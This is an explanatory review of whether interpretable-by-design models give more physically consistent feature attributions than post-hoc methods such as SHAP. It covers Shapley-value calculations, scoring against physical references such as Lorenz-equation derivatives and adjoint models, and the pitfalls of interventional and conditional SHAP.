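# Do interpretable-by-design models give more physically consistent attributions than post-hoc explanations of black-box models?

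## Feature attributions, transparent models and physical consistency

A feature attribution is a score for how much one input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. For example, if a model predicts a building's heating load from its shape, glazing and orientation, attributions divide the predicted load among those inputs. Engineers use these scores to debug models, but scientists usually also want to learn about what is being modelled. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) describe scientists as interested in models only as a means of studying phenomena, and cite studies that use fitted models to infer which factors predict crop yield or seasonal rainfall. In such studies, the attributions have to describe the crops or the weather as well as the model.

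Researchers therefore check attributions for physical consistency, meaning how well the scores agree in ranking, sign or shape with what is known about the system. *Interpretable Neural Networks to Predict Momentum Fluxes of Orographic Gravity Waves* (2026), a study of atmospheric waves that form over mountains, gives physical consistency and trust as its reasons for analysing how its networks work. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CFNN* that scientific discovery requires architectures with physically consistent attributions. They report that their own, more transparent architecture matches building physics better than a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard fully connected neural network. Transparency may explain this result, but so could a closer fit to the data, a stronger built-in constraint or a weak baseline.

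### Local and global attributions, and the Shapley value

A local attribution concerns one prediction, and a global attribution concerns a model's predictions over a whole dataset. Many scientific studies obtain both from SHAP, a family of methods that divides a prediction among the inputs by the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, treat the inputs as the players. For any subset S of the inputs, they take v(S) to be the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. With M inputs in all, the attribution of input i is

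φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in expected output when input i becomes known. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is thus the average contribution of an input over every order in which the inputs could enter.

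An attribution for the function f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1) can divide the output of 3 between the two inputs, which are independent and each average zero. The expected output is 0 when neither input is known. Knowing only x₁ = 1 raises it to 2, because the product term then averages zero, and knowing only x₂ = 1 leaves it at 0. If x₁ is revealed first, it therefore contributes 2 and x₂ contributes 1. If x₂ is revealed first, it contributes 0 and x₁ contributes 3. Averaging the two orders gives 2.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂, which sum to the prediction of 3.

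The Shapley rule splits the product term evenly between the two inputs, which gives x₂ its 0.5. The SHAP interaction values that Lundberg and colleagues also define keep the product separate. For this function they give 2 to x₁ alone, nothing to x₂ alone, and 1 to the pair. A common global score is the average magnitude of the local scores. If both inputs take the values −1 and +1 with equal chance, this score is 2 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. It does not show the direction of the effect, because the local score of x₂ is +0.5 at (1, 1) and −0.5 at (1, −1), and both have the same magnitude.

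This calculation was easy because the inputs were independent. When inputs are correlated, knowing one changes what to expect of the other, and v(S) has more than one defensible definition. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on whether an analyst wants to describe the model or the data.

### Explaining a model afterwards and building a readable one

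SHAP is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method computes it after training. An interpretable-by-design model instead has a structure that lets a reader see how the inputs produce the output. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish the two approaches by timing. The analyst either constrains the form of the model before fitting it, or fits a model freely and extracts information from it later. An interpretable-by-design model has built-in attributions, which the analyst takes directly from its components. The function f above is an example, because the terms 2x₁ and x₁x₂ are visible in its formula.

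Several families of models aim for this kind of readability. Additive models sum learned curves, called shape functions, one for each input, and sometimes include extra terms for pairs of inputs. Continued-fraction networks, such as those in *CoFrNets* (Puri, 2025), compute their output through nested fractions of the form a₀ + 1/(a₁ + 1/(a₂ + …)), whose terms depend on the inputs. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks put a learned one-dimensional curve, usually a spline, on each connection between units. Some attention networks learn a mask that weights the inputs for each prediction, and users read the mask as importance scores. Symbolic regression searches for an explicit formula that fits the data.

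These families are transparent to different degrees. Wang and colleagues, for example, call their continued-fraction networks "grey-box" models. Researchers can also run SHAP on a transparent model. A study that finds better attributions in a transparent network may therefore have changed the architecture, the attribution method or both, and readers can tell which only from the details of its set-up.

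### From the world to the attribution

A physical system generates data, training turns the data into a model, and an explainer or a human reader turns the model into attribution scores. Murdoch and colleagues identify errors in the last two steps. A model can approximate the relationships in the data badly (low predictive accuracy), and an interpretation can misdescribe what the model learned (low descriptive accuracy). Descriptive accuracy is close to what most of the literature calls faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution describes what the model computes.

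The two errors can look alike. Suppose that the function f, 2x₁ + x₁x₂, is the true law of some system, and that an analyst fits an additive model with no pair terms. The product x₁x₂ averages zero at any fixed value of either input, so the best additive fit is 2x₁. The model's built-in attribution for x₂ is therefore zero everywhere, which is perfectly faithful to the model but physically wrong. A second analyst trains a black-box model, one whose computation nobody can follow by inspection, and it recovers the law exactly. This analyst then summarises the model with a linear approximation fitted over the whole dataset. The best linear approximation is also 2x₁, so x₂ again scores zero. Both analysts wrongly report that x₂ has no effect, but the first needs a more flexible model and the second needs a better explanation.

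*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a real failure at the model step. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs. Saliency maps, which are attributions for individual pixels, highlighted the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. To test whether the networks used the markers, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the attribution was faithful. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks had learned to recognize the source. They lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

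More testing exposes a shortcut like this only if the tests include cases where the shortcut fails. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect prediction would not ensure that a faithful explanation of a model describes the system being predicted. Two models could agree with nature on every input but compute their outputs differently, so faithful explanations of them would describe two different structures. Accuracy checks compare predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness checks compare explanations with models, so neither tests whether an explanation matches the structure of the system. Such disagreement between models is common in practice. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) covers 93,510 comparisons and finds that models with equivalent predictions can give different attributions, with large differences between model types such as trees and linear models.

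Physical consistency depends on both steps being correct, unless two errors happen to cancel. It also depends on the physical reference, meaning the expert ranking, formula or equation used to judge the attribution. Even a known law can allow more than one reference. At the point (1, 1), the input x₂ gets 0.5 under the Shapley rule, 1 if it enters last and 0 if it enters first.

The reference is even harder to define when physicists are thinking of causes. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, build small artificial systems in which the causes are known. In one, x₁ affects the outcome only through x₂. A predictor given both inputs relies on x₂, so x₁ gets a low SHAP importance, although changing x₁ would change the outcome considerably. In another, the outcome causes x₁, so x₁ gets a high importance although changing it would not affect the outcome. A physicist's ranking of inputs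 by the effect of changing them can therefore differ from a SHAP ranking without either being wrong. *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning* (2026), a study of hardness measurements, rightly warns that its SHAP plots describe how each trained model uses its inputs and are not evidence of a physical mechanism. Three inputs received 87% of the total attribution for its random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, while the attribution for an MLP on the same task was spread more widely.

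### Rudin's argument for transparent models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) is the best-known case for transparent models, and it concerns courts, hospitals and lenders. Rudin argues that if a separate explanation matched a black box completely, it would be the same function, and users could keep the explanation and discard the black box. If the match is incomplete, the explanation is wrong in some places, and users do not know where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case out of ten.

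Two models can reach the same output from different inputs, so agreement on outputs does not show that they use the same features. COMPAS is a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to its scores and accused it of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. This dispute would not arise with a transparent model, because people could read the calculation that produces the prediction.

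Rudin rejects the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better, for tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data. A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Such cases are to be expected because finite data often allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, known together as a Rashomon set, and a large one probably contains a model that people can read.

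The dilemma applies most strongly to explanations meant to imitate a whole model. A Shapley value summarises only one prediction, and Lundberg and colleagues can calculate it for tree ensembles without random sampling. Such a summary can be correct and still leave out most of the model. For example, nobody could reconstruct f from the scores 2.5 and 0.5. Rudin allows for this and proposes calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

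Rudin's argument does not guarantee physical consistency. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean how a model works, not how the world works, and declines to argue that nature is full of simple truths. The Rashomon set is also a difficulty for scientists. If many models fit equally well, several of them may be readable, each with its own exact attributions, and scientists cannot use the data to choose between them. Rudin welcomes the freedom this gives experts to pick the model that makes sense to them. But a physicist who picks a model because it looks right has already used the physical reference, so the model's later agreement with that reference is not independent evidence.

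Domain knowledge can also enter earlier, through the choice of model. Rudin counts a model as interpretable if its form obeys structural knowledge of the domain, including monotonicity, causality and physical constraints. Oh and Jin regard any such constraint as a claim the modeller makes about the system by choosing the architecture. If that claim is true, the attributions may be correct because of the constraint, and a black box trained under the same constraint might give correct attributions too.

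Transparency can also be a disadvantage when fitting the model. Murdoch and colleagues point out that constraining a model shrinks the range of functions it can fit, and they recommend the approach mainly when the underlying relationship is fairly simple. Freiesleben and colleagues cite a medical example from the statistician Leo Breiman in which post-hoc analysis of a flexible model supported more correct conclusions than a standard interpretable model did. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues against Rudin that local explanations, although incomplete, can generate hypotheses for scientists to test. Oh and Jin accept this use only if evidence from outside the model supports the hypothesis.

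### Interpretability and explainability in physics

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to map that understanding onto existing knowledge in the field. Rudin instead uses "explainable" machine learning to mean a black box with a post-hoc explanation. In the physics review, a model can gain either property by design or through later analysis.

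Interpretability in this sense depends mainly on a model's form. Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1 in standard units, because a reader can follow the formula either way. Explainability requires comparing the model with something outside it. An explainable model must be at least partly interpretable, but models are often interpretable without being explainable. For example, cosmologists describe the density of dark matter halos with simple empirical curves, such as a double power law. They know how each parameter changes the curve but cannot explain why halos have that shape. Similarly, a built-in attribution can be fully legible without having any known physical meaning.

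Some designs do not even guarantee that a model is legible. Gambhir and colleagues consider it unclear how far attention weights reflect the computation in a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. They also describe a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions a model can represent. They suggest that the best scientific choice is often the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the problem.

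Gambhir and colleagues' advice on SHAP applies to any attribution compared with physics. A ranking that matches expectations shows that the model is consistent with them, but the model may still be incorrect. A surprising ranking may point to a bad model, a bug or a discovery. They therefore ask researchers to decide, before looking at the scores, which results would make them reject or change the model, much as experimenters blind their analyses. They add that physicists rarely calculate Shapley values for the original theory, so the attributions are usually compared with a qualitative expectation.

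## How agreement with physics is scored

Physicists often compare attributions with an expert's ranking of the inputs. Stricter references come from artificial data with irrelevant inputs added, data generated by a known formula, and the derivatives of a system's governing equations.

### Physical references, from weakest to strongest

An expert ranking lists the inputs in order of expected importance, as Wang and colleagues do for eight building features. Experts can rank the inputs of almost any real system, but a ranking contains no magnitudes, signs or curve shapes, so a model can match it and still have the wrong relationship for every input. The ranking may also not suit the dataset. If all the buildings in a sample had nearly the same height, height would contribute little to differences between predictions, however much it matters in the physics.

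Researchers who plant features in artificial data know which inputs matter. In a separate test of this kind, Wang and colleagues compute an outcome from four signal inputs and add nuisance inputs: random numbers, near-copies of the signals, and a deceptive input that correlates with the outcome only in the training data. Attribution to a random input is clearly an error by the model or the explainer, but attribution to a near-copy is less clearly wrong because a model can predict well from the copy. Knowing which inputs are signals also doesn't establish how much credit each one deserves.

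A known formula can supply the true contribution of each input. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) generates its outcome as a sum of separate functions, F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … With a baseline of zero, the true contribution of input i is Cᵢ(xᵢ). A formula with interactions, such as 2x₁ + x₁x₂, still allows more than one reference attribution.

A network trained on data that a formula describes may not have learned that formula. Lee and Wong (2025) avoid this problem in *XAI-Units* by using models with known internal mechanisms and testing whether attribution methods recover them. Their scores therefore measure faithfulness to the model rather than physical consistency.

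Derivatives of the governing equations show how much each output would change if one input changed slightly, at any chosen state of the system. They give the sign and size of each effect and reflect interactions between inputs, and scientists can calculate them without a trained model. Meteorologists do this with adjoint models, which calculate how sensitive one forecast quantity is to every input. The derivatives hold only for small changes, and the equations only approximate the real atmosphere.

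### The scores

The most common score for rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. For n inputs without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where dᵢ is the difference between input i's rank in the attribution and its rank in the reference. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and random rankings average 0.

Pairwise ranking consistency is the share of input pairs that both rankings put in the same order:

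consistency = (pairs in the same order) / [n(n − 1)/2].

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) calls this score pairwise rank agreement and uses it to compare two explanations. Random rankings score 50% on average.

Top-k recovery is |T ∩ P| / k, where T is the set of the k most important inputs in the reference and P is the set of the k most important inputs in the attribution. It ignores the order within the top k and all inputs ranked below it.

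For planted features, the noise-to-signal attribution ratio is

NSR = Σ |φⱼ| over noise inputs / Σ |φᵢ| over signal inputs.

Some researchers instead report the noise share, which is the fraction of the total attribution that goes to noise inputs and equals NSR/(1 + NSR). Both the NSR and the noise share depend on how many noise inputs the researcher added. If an attribution is spread evenly over 5 signal and 15 noise inputs, the NSR is 3 and the noise share is 75%.

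Sign agreement is the share of inputs for which the attribution and the reference have the same sign. Researchers usually leave out inputs with a reference value near zero. *OpenXAI* (2022) includes a stricter version that counts an input only if it is in the top k of both explanations and has the same sign in both. If physics requires the output to rise with an input, a monotonicity check measures the share of steps along that input over which the model's output rises.

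To check the direction of an effect with SHAP, an analyst has to plot the SHAP values against the input and look at the slope, because the sign of a single value doesn't show the direction. For the function 2x₁, with x₁ averaging zero, the SHAP value at x₁ = −1 is −2, although raising x₁ always raises the output.

### One swapped pair among eight inputs

Eight inputs form 28 pairs. Suppose an attribution ranks the inputs exactly as the reference does, with shares of 30, 20, 15, 12, 9, 7, 4 and 3% of the total. For the noise-to-signal ratio, suppose the last four are planted noise. The table shows how the scores change when two inputs swap shares.

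| Change | Spearman ρ | Pairs in the right order | Top-3 recovery | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 28 of 28 | 3 of 3 | 0.30 |
| Swap 1st and 2nd | 0.98 | 27 of 28 | 3 of 3 | 0.30 |
| Swap 3rd and 4th | 0.98 | 27 of 28 | 2 of 3 | 0.30 |
| Swap 4th and 8th | 0.62 | 21 of 28 | 3 of 3 | 0.47 |
| Swap 1st and 8th | −0.17 | 15 of 28 | 2 of 3 | 1.00 |

Swapping the 3rd and 4th ranks lowers top-3 recovery by the same amount as swapping the 1st and 8th, though the second error is much larger. Swapping the 4th and 8th does not change top-3 recovery. Sign agreement is the same in every row because only the magnitudes change.

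With only eight inputs, a fairly high correlation can arise by chance. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, the correlation must reach 0.738 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and 0.881 at the 1% level. A one-sided test, which looks only for positive agreement, lowers the 5% threshold to 0.643. The ranking with 4th and 8th exchanged falls below even that threshold, although six of its eight inputs are in the right place.

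The other scores are no better at distinguishing agreement with physics from chance. Of the 40,320 possible orders of eight inputs, 5.4% have at least 21 of the 28 pairs in the correct order, and 3.1% have at least 22. A random ranking recovers at least two of the top three inputs 29% of the time.

Small differences in ρ between models mean even less, because swapping two inputs that are two places apart in the ranking can change ρ by about 0.1. Retraining on more random splits of the data makes each model's average score more precise, but the ranking still has only eight inputs.

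### References from the Lorenz equations

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, built references for several attribution methods from the Lorenz-63 system, a much simplified model of convection:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The state circles within one of two lobes and crosses to the other at irregular intervals. Small differences in the starting state matter little inside a lobe but grow quickly in the region between the lobes.

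The network is an MLP with three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 units. It takes the current x, y and z and forecasts their values 0.25 time units later. The researchers simulated 200,000 steps, trained the network on the first 64% and tested it on the last 20%, where it explained 99.99% of the variance.

They used the equations to calculate J, the nine derivatives of the three forecast values with respect to the three inputs. They then replaced the network's gradient with J in the formulas of established attribution methods, which gave one reference for each family.

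| Family | Methods tested | Physical reference for input i |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Saliency (the plain gradient) | J |
| Attribution with an implicit baseline | Input×Gradient; layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with three rules | xᵢ × J |
| Attribution with an explicit baseline | Integrated Gradients; exact Shapley values | (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × the average of J between x′ and x |

LRP passes a prediction backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline x′ to the input. The references use no part of the trained network, so they cannot agree with an explanation merely because both came from the same model.

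Higgs and colleagues compared the methods with the references at 500 states, using four scores: sign agreement, how often a method found the most influential input, rank correlation, and magnitude correlation. Each family scored highest against its own reference. For the two attribution families, sign agreement was 0.90–1.00 with the matching reference and 0.65–0.76 with the other family's, where guessing would give about 0.5. Magnitude correlations differed more between matched and mismatched references, at 0.86–0.99 and 0.19–0.33. These correlations exclude one LRP rule that passes on only positive contributions, which correlated at 0.68 with Input×Gradient, compared with 0.95 for the other two rules.

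The methods thus measure different quantities, and a low score can mean that a researcher used the wrong reference. The signed scores of the sensitivity and implicit-baseline families were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02), although both described the same network. The choice of baseline also matters within a method. When Higgs and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients from the average state, the two lobes looked roughly alike. When they used a state at the edge of the left lobe as the baseline, importance almost vanished near that state and grew towards the right lobe. Both results are correct, because the first explains how the output differs from that at the average state and the second how it differs from that at the edge.

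Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This disagreement matters for claims about transparency because built-in and post-hoc attributions are often different quantities. For example, a linear coefficient is a derivative, while a SHAP value measures a departure from an average. If a study compares both with one expert list, the result depends partly on which quantity the expert had in mind.

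### Good forecasts with the wrong derivatives

The Lorenz network's explanations agreed least with physics inside the lobes, where its forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues compared the explanation error and the forecast error with the anisotropy of J, which is the ratio of the most to the least that J can stretch a small difference. Anisotropy is high in the unstable region between the lobes. As anisotropy rose, the explanation error fell for six of the seven methods, with rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80, and the forecast error rose weakly (0.23).

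The researchers think that errors do not grow quickly in stable regions, so a network can get the derivatives wrong in many ways and still forecast well. In the unstable region, forecasts are harder for any model, but the network had learned the direction in which differences grow. But part of the pattern may come from the score. The researchers measured explanation error by the angle between attribution and reference, so an error of a given size produces a larger angle where the true derivatives are small, as they tend to be inside the lobes.

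In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four neural architectures on the same simulations of two-dimensional convection. All four kept their average forecast error below about 12% over 100 steps. They then compared the networks' gradients with those of an adjoint model of the same simulation. The best forecaster, IFactFormer-RB, had an average relative error of about 0.6. The other three had errors between 1.4 and about 2, which is worse than the error of 1 that a gradient of zero everywhere would give. The second-best forecaster, a Swin Transformer, matched the adjoint no better than the worst forecaster did.

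When the team perturbed the starting states, each network responded much as its own gradients predicted. The gradients were therefore faithful to the networks, which had learned the wrong dependencies. Training on forecast error constrains a network's outputs directly but its derivatives only indirectly. The experiment shows that a better fit need not bring better physical consistency, but it does not test whether transparency helps, because all four architectures are black boxes.

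Chen, Zhan and colleagues had no adjoint to compare with the gradients of a second network, which forecasts El Niño. Instead, they checked that the gradients were stable across 11 El Niño events, predicted the network's response to larger perturbations and agreed with known precursors. They regard this as weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

### A tabular benchmark with known answers

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, combines planted noise with known formulas to compare five attribution methods on tabular data. The paper's own method, AGOP-IxG, modifies Input×Gradient. It averages the products of the network's gradients over the training data, M = (1/n) Σ g gᵀ, and keeps only the strongest directions of this matrix, M_K. The attribution of input j is then

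eⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)(gM_K)ⱼ,

where x̄ⱼ is the input's training mean. The matrix removes directions in which the network's output rarely varies.

The benchmark has three artificial tasks, each with 5,000 samples, 20 inputs and three classes. Each class has a score function, and the label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added. In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of five inputs. The sparse nonlinear task also uses five inputs, in functions such as sin(x₀) + x₁². The interaction task uses six, in functions such as x₀x₁ + x₂. All other inputs are noise. An MLP reached test accuracies of 92.1%, 85.1% and 84.0% on the three tasks, respectively. The reference attribution multiplies each input by the derivative of the true score function. Katakam averages the results over four random seeds.

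| Method (Spearman ρ / noise share) | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 / 0.066 | 0.516 / 0.244 | 0.534 / 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 / 0.160 | 0.511 / 0.409 | 0.466 / 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 / 0.245 | 0.403 / 0.453 | 0.432 / 0.526 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.521 / 0.299 | 0.400 / 0.461 | 0.431 / 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.696 / 0.172 | 0.358 / 0.619 | 0.230 / 0.629 |

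LIME, which fits a small linear model around each prediction, does well on the linear task and badly on the others. It also has the best top-k recovery on the linear task, 0.915 against 0.895 for AGOP-IxG. On this measure, SHAP and AGOP-IxG nearly tie on the sparse task (0.515 and 0.514), and AGOP-IxG leads 0.521 to 0.478 on the interaction task.

The rank correlations are better than they look, because the noise inputs all tie at a true attribution of zero in the reference, while most methods give each of them a slightly different score. With 15 ties among 20 inputs, a method that ranks everything else perfectly reaches only about 0.76. Spreading attribution evenly over all inputs would give a noise share of 0.75 on the first two tasks and 0.70 on the third, so the methods' noise shares are less impressive than they seem. LIME's 0.63 on the interaction task, for example, is not much better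 than an even spread.

The reference suits some methods more than others. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that gradients are not a suitable ground truth for methods such as SHAP, which divide a model's output among its inputs. SHAP still beat plain Input×Gradient on all three tasks, so the choice of reference does not explain the whole ranking.

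A more serious doubt is whether the attributions are faithful to the model. On the two nonlinear tasks, the MLP fitted its training data perfectly, including the noisy labels, so it may have used some of the noise inputs. Katakam excludes misclassified samples from the scores because the network may have relied on different inputs for them, but the same could be true of correctly classified samples. If so, a filter that removes noise makes the attribution match the formula better but describe the model less accurately.

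Katakam also tested global rankings on two real datasets, one on personal income and one on credit card default. The test, called ROAR, replaces the top-ranked inputs with their averages, retrains the model and measures how fast accuracy falls. The five methods barely differed, with areas under the accuracy curve of 0.394 to 0.401 on the income data and 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit data. AGOP-IxG came last on income and third on credit, although it led on individual predictions.

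Katakam attributes the gap to averaging over many predictions, which can hide differences between methods. But the per-sample scores come from artificial data and the global scores from real data, so the experiment changed both the data and the type of score. The income data also contain redundant inputs. Removing the top 5–10% of inputs slightly raised accuracy for four of the methods, probably because the retrained model used correlated inputs instead.

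### When experts are the reference

For most real systems, researchers have neither a formula nor an adjoint and must rely on expert judgement. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely an explanation resembles human annotations. Rank correlation with an expert's list measures plausibility in the same way.

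A program that ignored the model and always printed the expert's list would score perfectly, with a correlation of 1 and all 28 pairs in order. Milder versions of this problem can arise in ordinary work, for example if an analyst tries several baselines and keeps the plot that looks most physical. Katakam calls evaluation circular when it relies on expert plausibility or on agreement between methods.

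Choosing an explainer by expert preference does the most harm when the model is wrong. For example, some networks detected COVID-19 from the markers on chest radiographs. A radiologist would probably have preferred a map that highlighted the lungs, and a team that chose its explainer by that preference would have missed the networks' reliance on the markers. Higgs and colleagues point out that experts can also disagree about what is physically reasonable.

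A faithfulness check must be one that an explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a method explains nothing about a model if randomising the model's weights leaves the method's output unchanged. The program that prints the expert's list would fail this test. Another check, from *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), treats the explanation as a small model and counts how often it gives nearly the same output as the black box at points around the input. Researchers can report either result beside the expert score.

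Attributions read exactly from a transparent model pass these checks by construction, but the comparison is circular if an expert picked the model because it looked right. Higgs and colleagues avoid this circularity by calculating their references from the equations alone. Their method requires exact derivatives, which scientists do not have for realistic models of the atmosphere.

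## Errors that SHAP and similar methods add to a trained model

A post-hoc attribution is calculated from a model's outputs or gradients, so, unlike one read from a transparent model, it can misdescribe even a model that has learned the physics perfectly. Some of this error is numerical and shrinks with more computation, but the rest remains because it depends on how the analyst defines a missing input.

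### How SHAP calculates its scores

A trained model needs a value for every input, so it cannot make a prediction with some of them missing. KernelSHAP, the most popular general-purpose version of SHAP, fills the gaps with values from other cases:

1. The analyst chooses a background sample, often about 100 rows of the training data.
2. The algorithm forms coalitions. A coalition is a subset S of the inputs that keep their values from the case under study.
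3. For each coalition, the algorithm fills in the remaining inputs from the background rows, runs the model on each completed row and averages the outputs. This average is v(S).
4. For each input, the algorithm averages the change in v(S) when that input joins a coalition, using the Shapley weights.

KernelSHAP does the last step by fitting a weighted linear regression, which gives the same answer if it includes every coalition. Eight inputs have 2⁸ = 256 coalitions, so with 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes about 25,600 runs of the model. Twenty inputs have more than a million coalitions, so KernelSHAP usually uses a random sample of them.

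### Interventional and conditional SHAP

There are two common ways to fill in the missing inputs. Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, draws them from the background without regard to the known inputs. Conditional SHAP draws them only from values that occur together with the known inputs:

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

In general, the two agree only if the inputs are independent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out. For an extreme case of dependence, take the model f = x₁ and let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁, with both averaging zero. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the expected outputs are:

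| Known inputs | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only in the third row. Interventional SHAP keeps x₂ at 1 and draws x₁ from the background, so the output averages zero. Conditional SHAP sets x₁ to 1 as well, because that is the only value consistent with x₂ = 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can enter gives scores of (1, 0) for interventional SHAP and (0.5, 0.5) for conditional SHAP.

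The interventional scores describe the formula, which does not use x₂. The conditional scores describe how much information each input gives about the output. If x₁ and x₂ were two thermometers in the same room, a physicist would have no reason to credit one over the other. But an engineer who wanted to know which thermometer the model uses would need the interventional scores, because conditional SHAP would also give (0.5, 0.5) for the model f = x₂.

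Researchers disagree about whether attributions should credit an input that the model does not use. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), some find this paradoxical, while others want attributions to show such indirect influence. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021), like Chen, Janizek and colleagues, makes the choice depend on the question. It also adds a third kind of filling for questions about causes, which uses knowledge of which inputs affect which others. The usual name "interventional" can mislead scientists. As *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains, the intervention changes the numbers that enter the model, not the quantities in the world.

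Most software uses interventional filling, largely for convenience. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) says that the original SHAP paper defined missing inputs by conditioning, then assumed independent inputs because analysts rarely know the exact data distribution. That distribution remains difficult to estimate, and *shapiq* (2024) cites a benchmark of several estimation methods in which none was clearly best. Conditional SHAP therefore adds its own estimation error.

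### Inputs outside the data

Interventional SHAP often runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as rows where x₁ and x₂ differ in the copy example. This does no harm for f = x₁. The model g = 6x₁ − 5x₂ agrees with f on every real case, because x₁ always equals x₂, but at (1, 1) interventional SHAP gives g scores of 6 and −5. These scores are faithful to how g responds to each input, but that response appears only where there are no data. A physicist could mistake the −5 for a strong negative effect.

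SHAP can also make the opposite error and assign zero to an input that affects the output. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function of two inputs whose data lie on a ring. The output varies with the first input, but that input's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. They used an optimisation program to choose outputs off the ring that cancel the first input's effect on the ring. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an exact cancellation, but the example shows that an analyst cannot safely discard an input just because its average SHAP score is low.

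Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data independently before running KernelSHAP. They prove that a small average score on the shuffled data guarantees that the input has little effect on the model, even if KernelSHAP approximates the Shapley values badly. A large score, however, doesn't guarantee that the input affects the output on real data. Under g, x₂ gets a large score on shuffled data, although x₁ alone determines the output in every real case.

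### Background and sampling error

SHAP scores measure departures from the background average. For f = x₁ at x₁ = 1, the score of x₁ is 1 if x₁ averages 0 in the background, but 0.9 if it averages 0.1 by chance. A larger random background reduces this sampling error. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of cement-like materials made from slag, tried backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows on models with 7 to 23 inputs. The scores barely changed between 150 and 200 rows.

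Sampling coalitions adds a separate error, which analysts can estimate. In an example in *Shapley Values* (2025), this error fell with the square root of the number of sampled coalitions, so halving it took four times as many. A standard statistical formula predicted its size accurately from only 256 samples. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that the error disappears once the algorithm has evaluated every coalition. The eight building features that Wang and colleagues use have only 256 coalitions.

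Researchers who want to separate the two errors need to check what their software randomises. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares scores from five random backgrounds of 100 rows, but notes that KernelSHAP's seed setting does not control which coalitions it samples. Some of the variation between runs may therefore come from coalition sampling.

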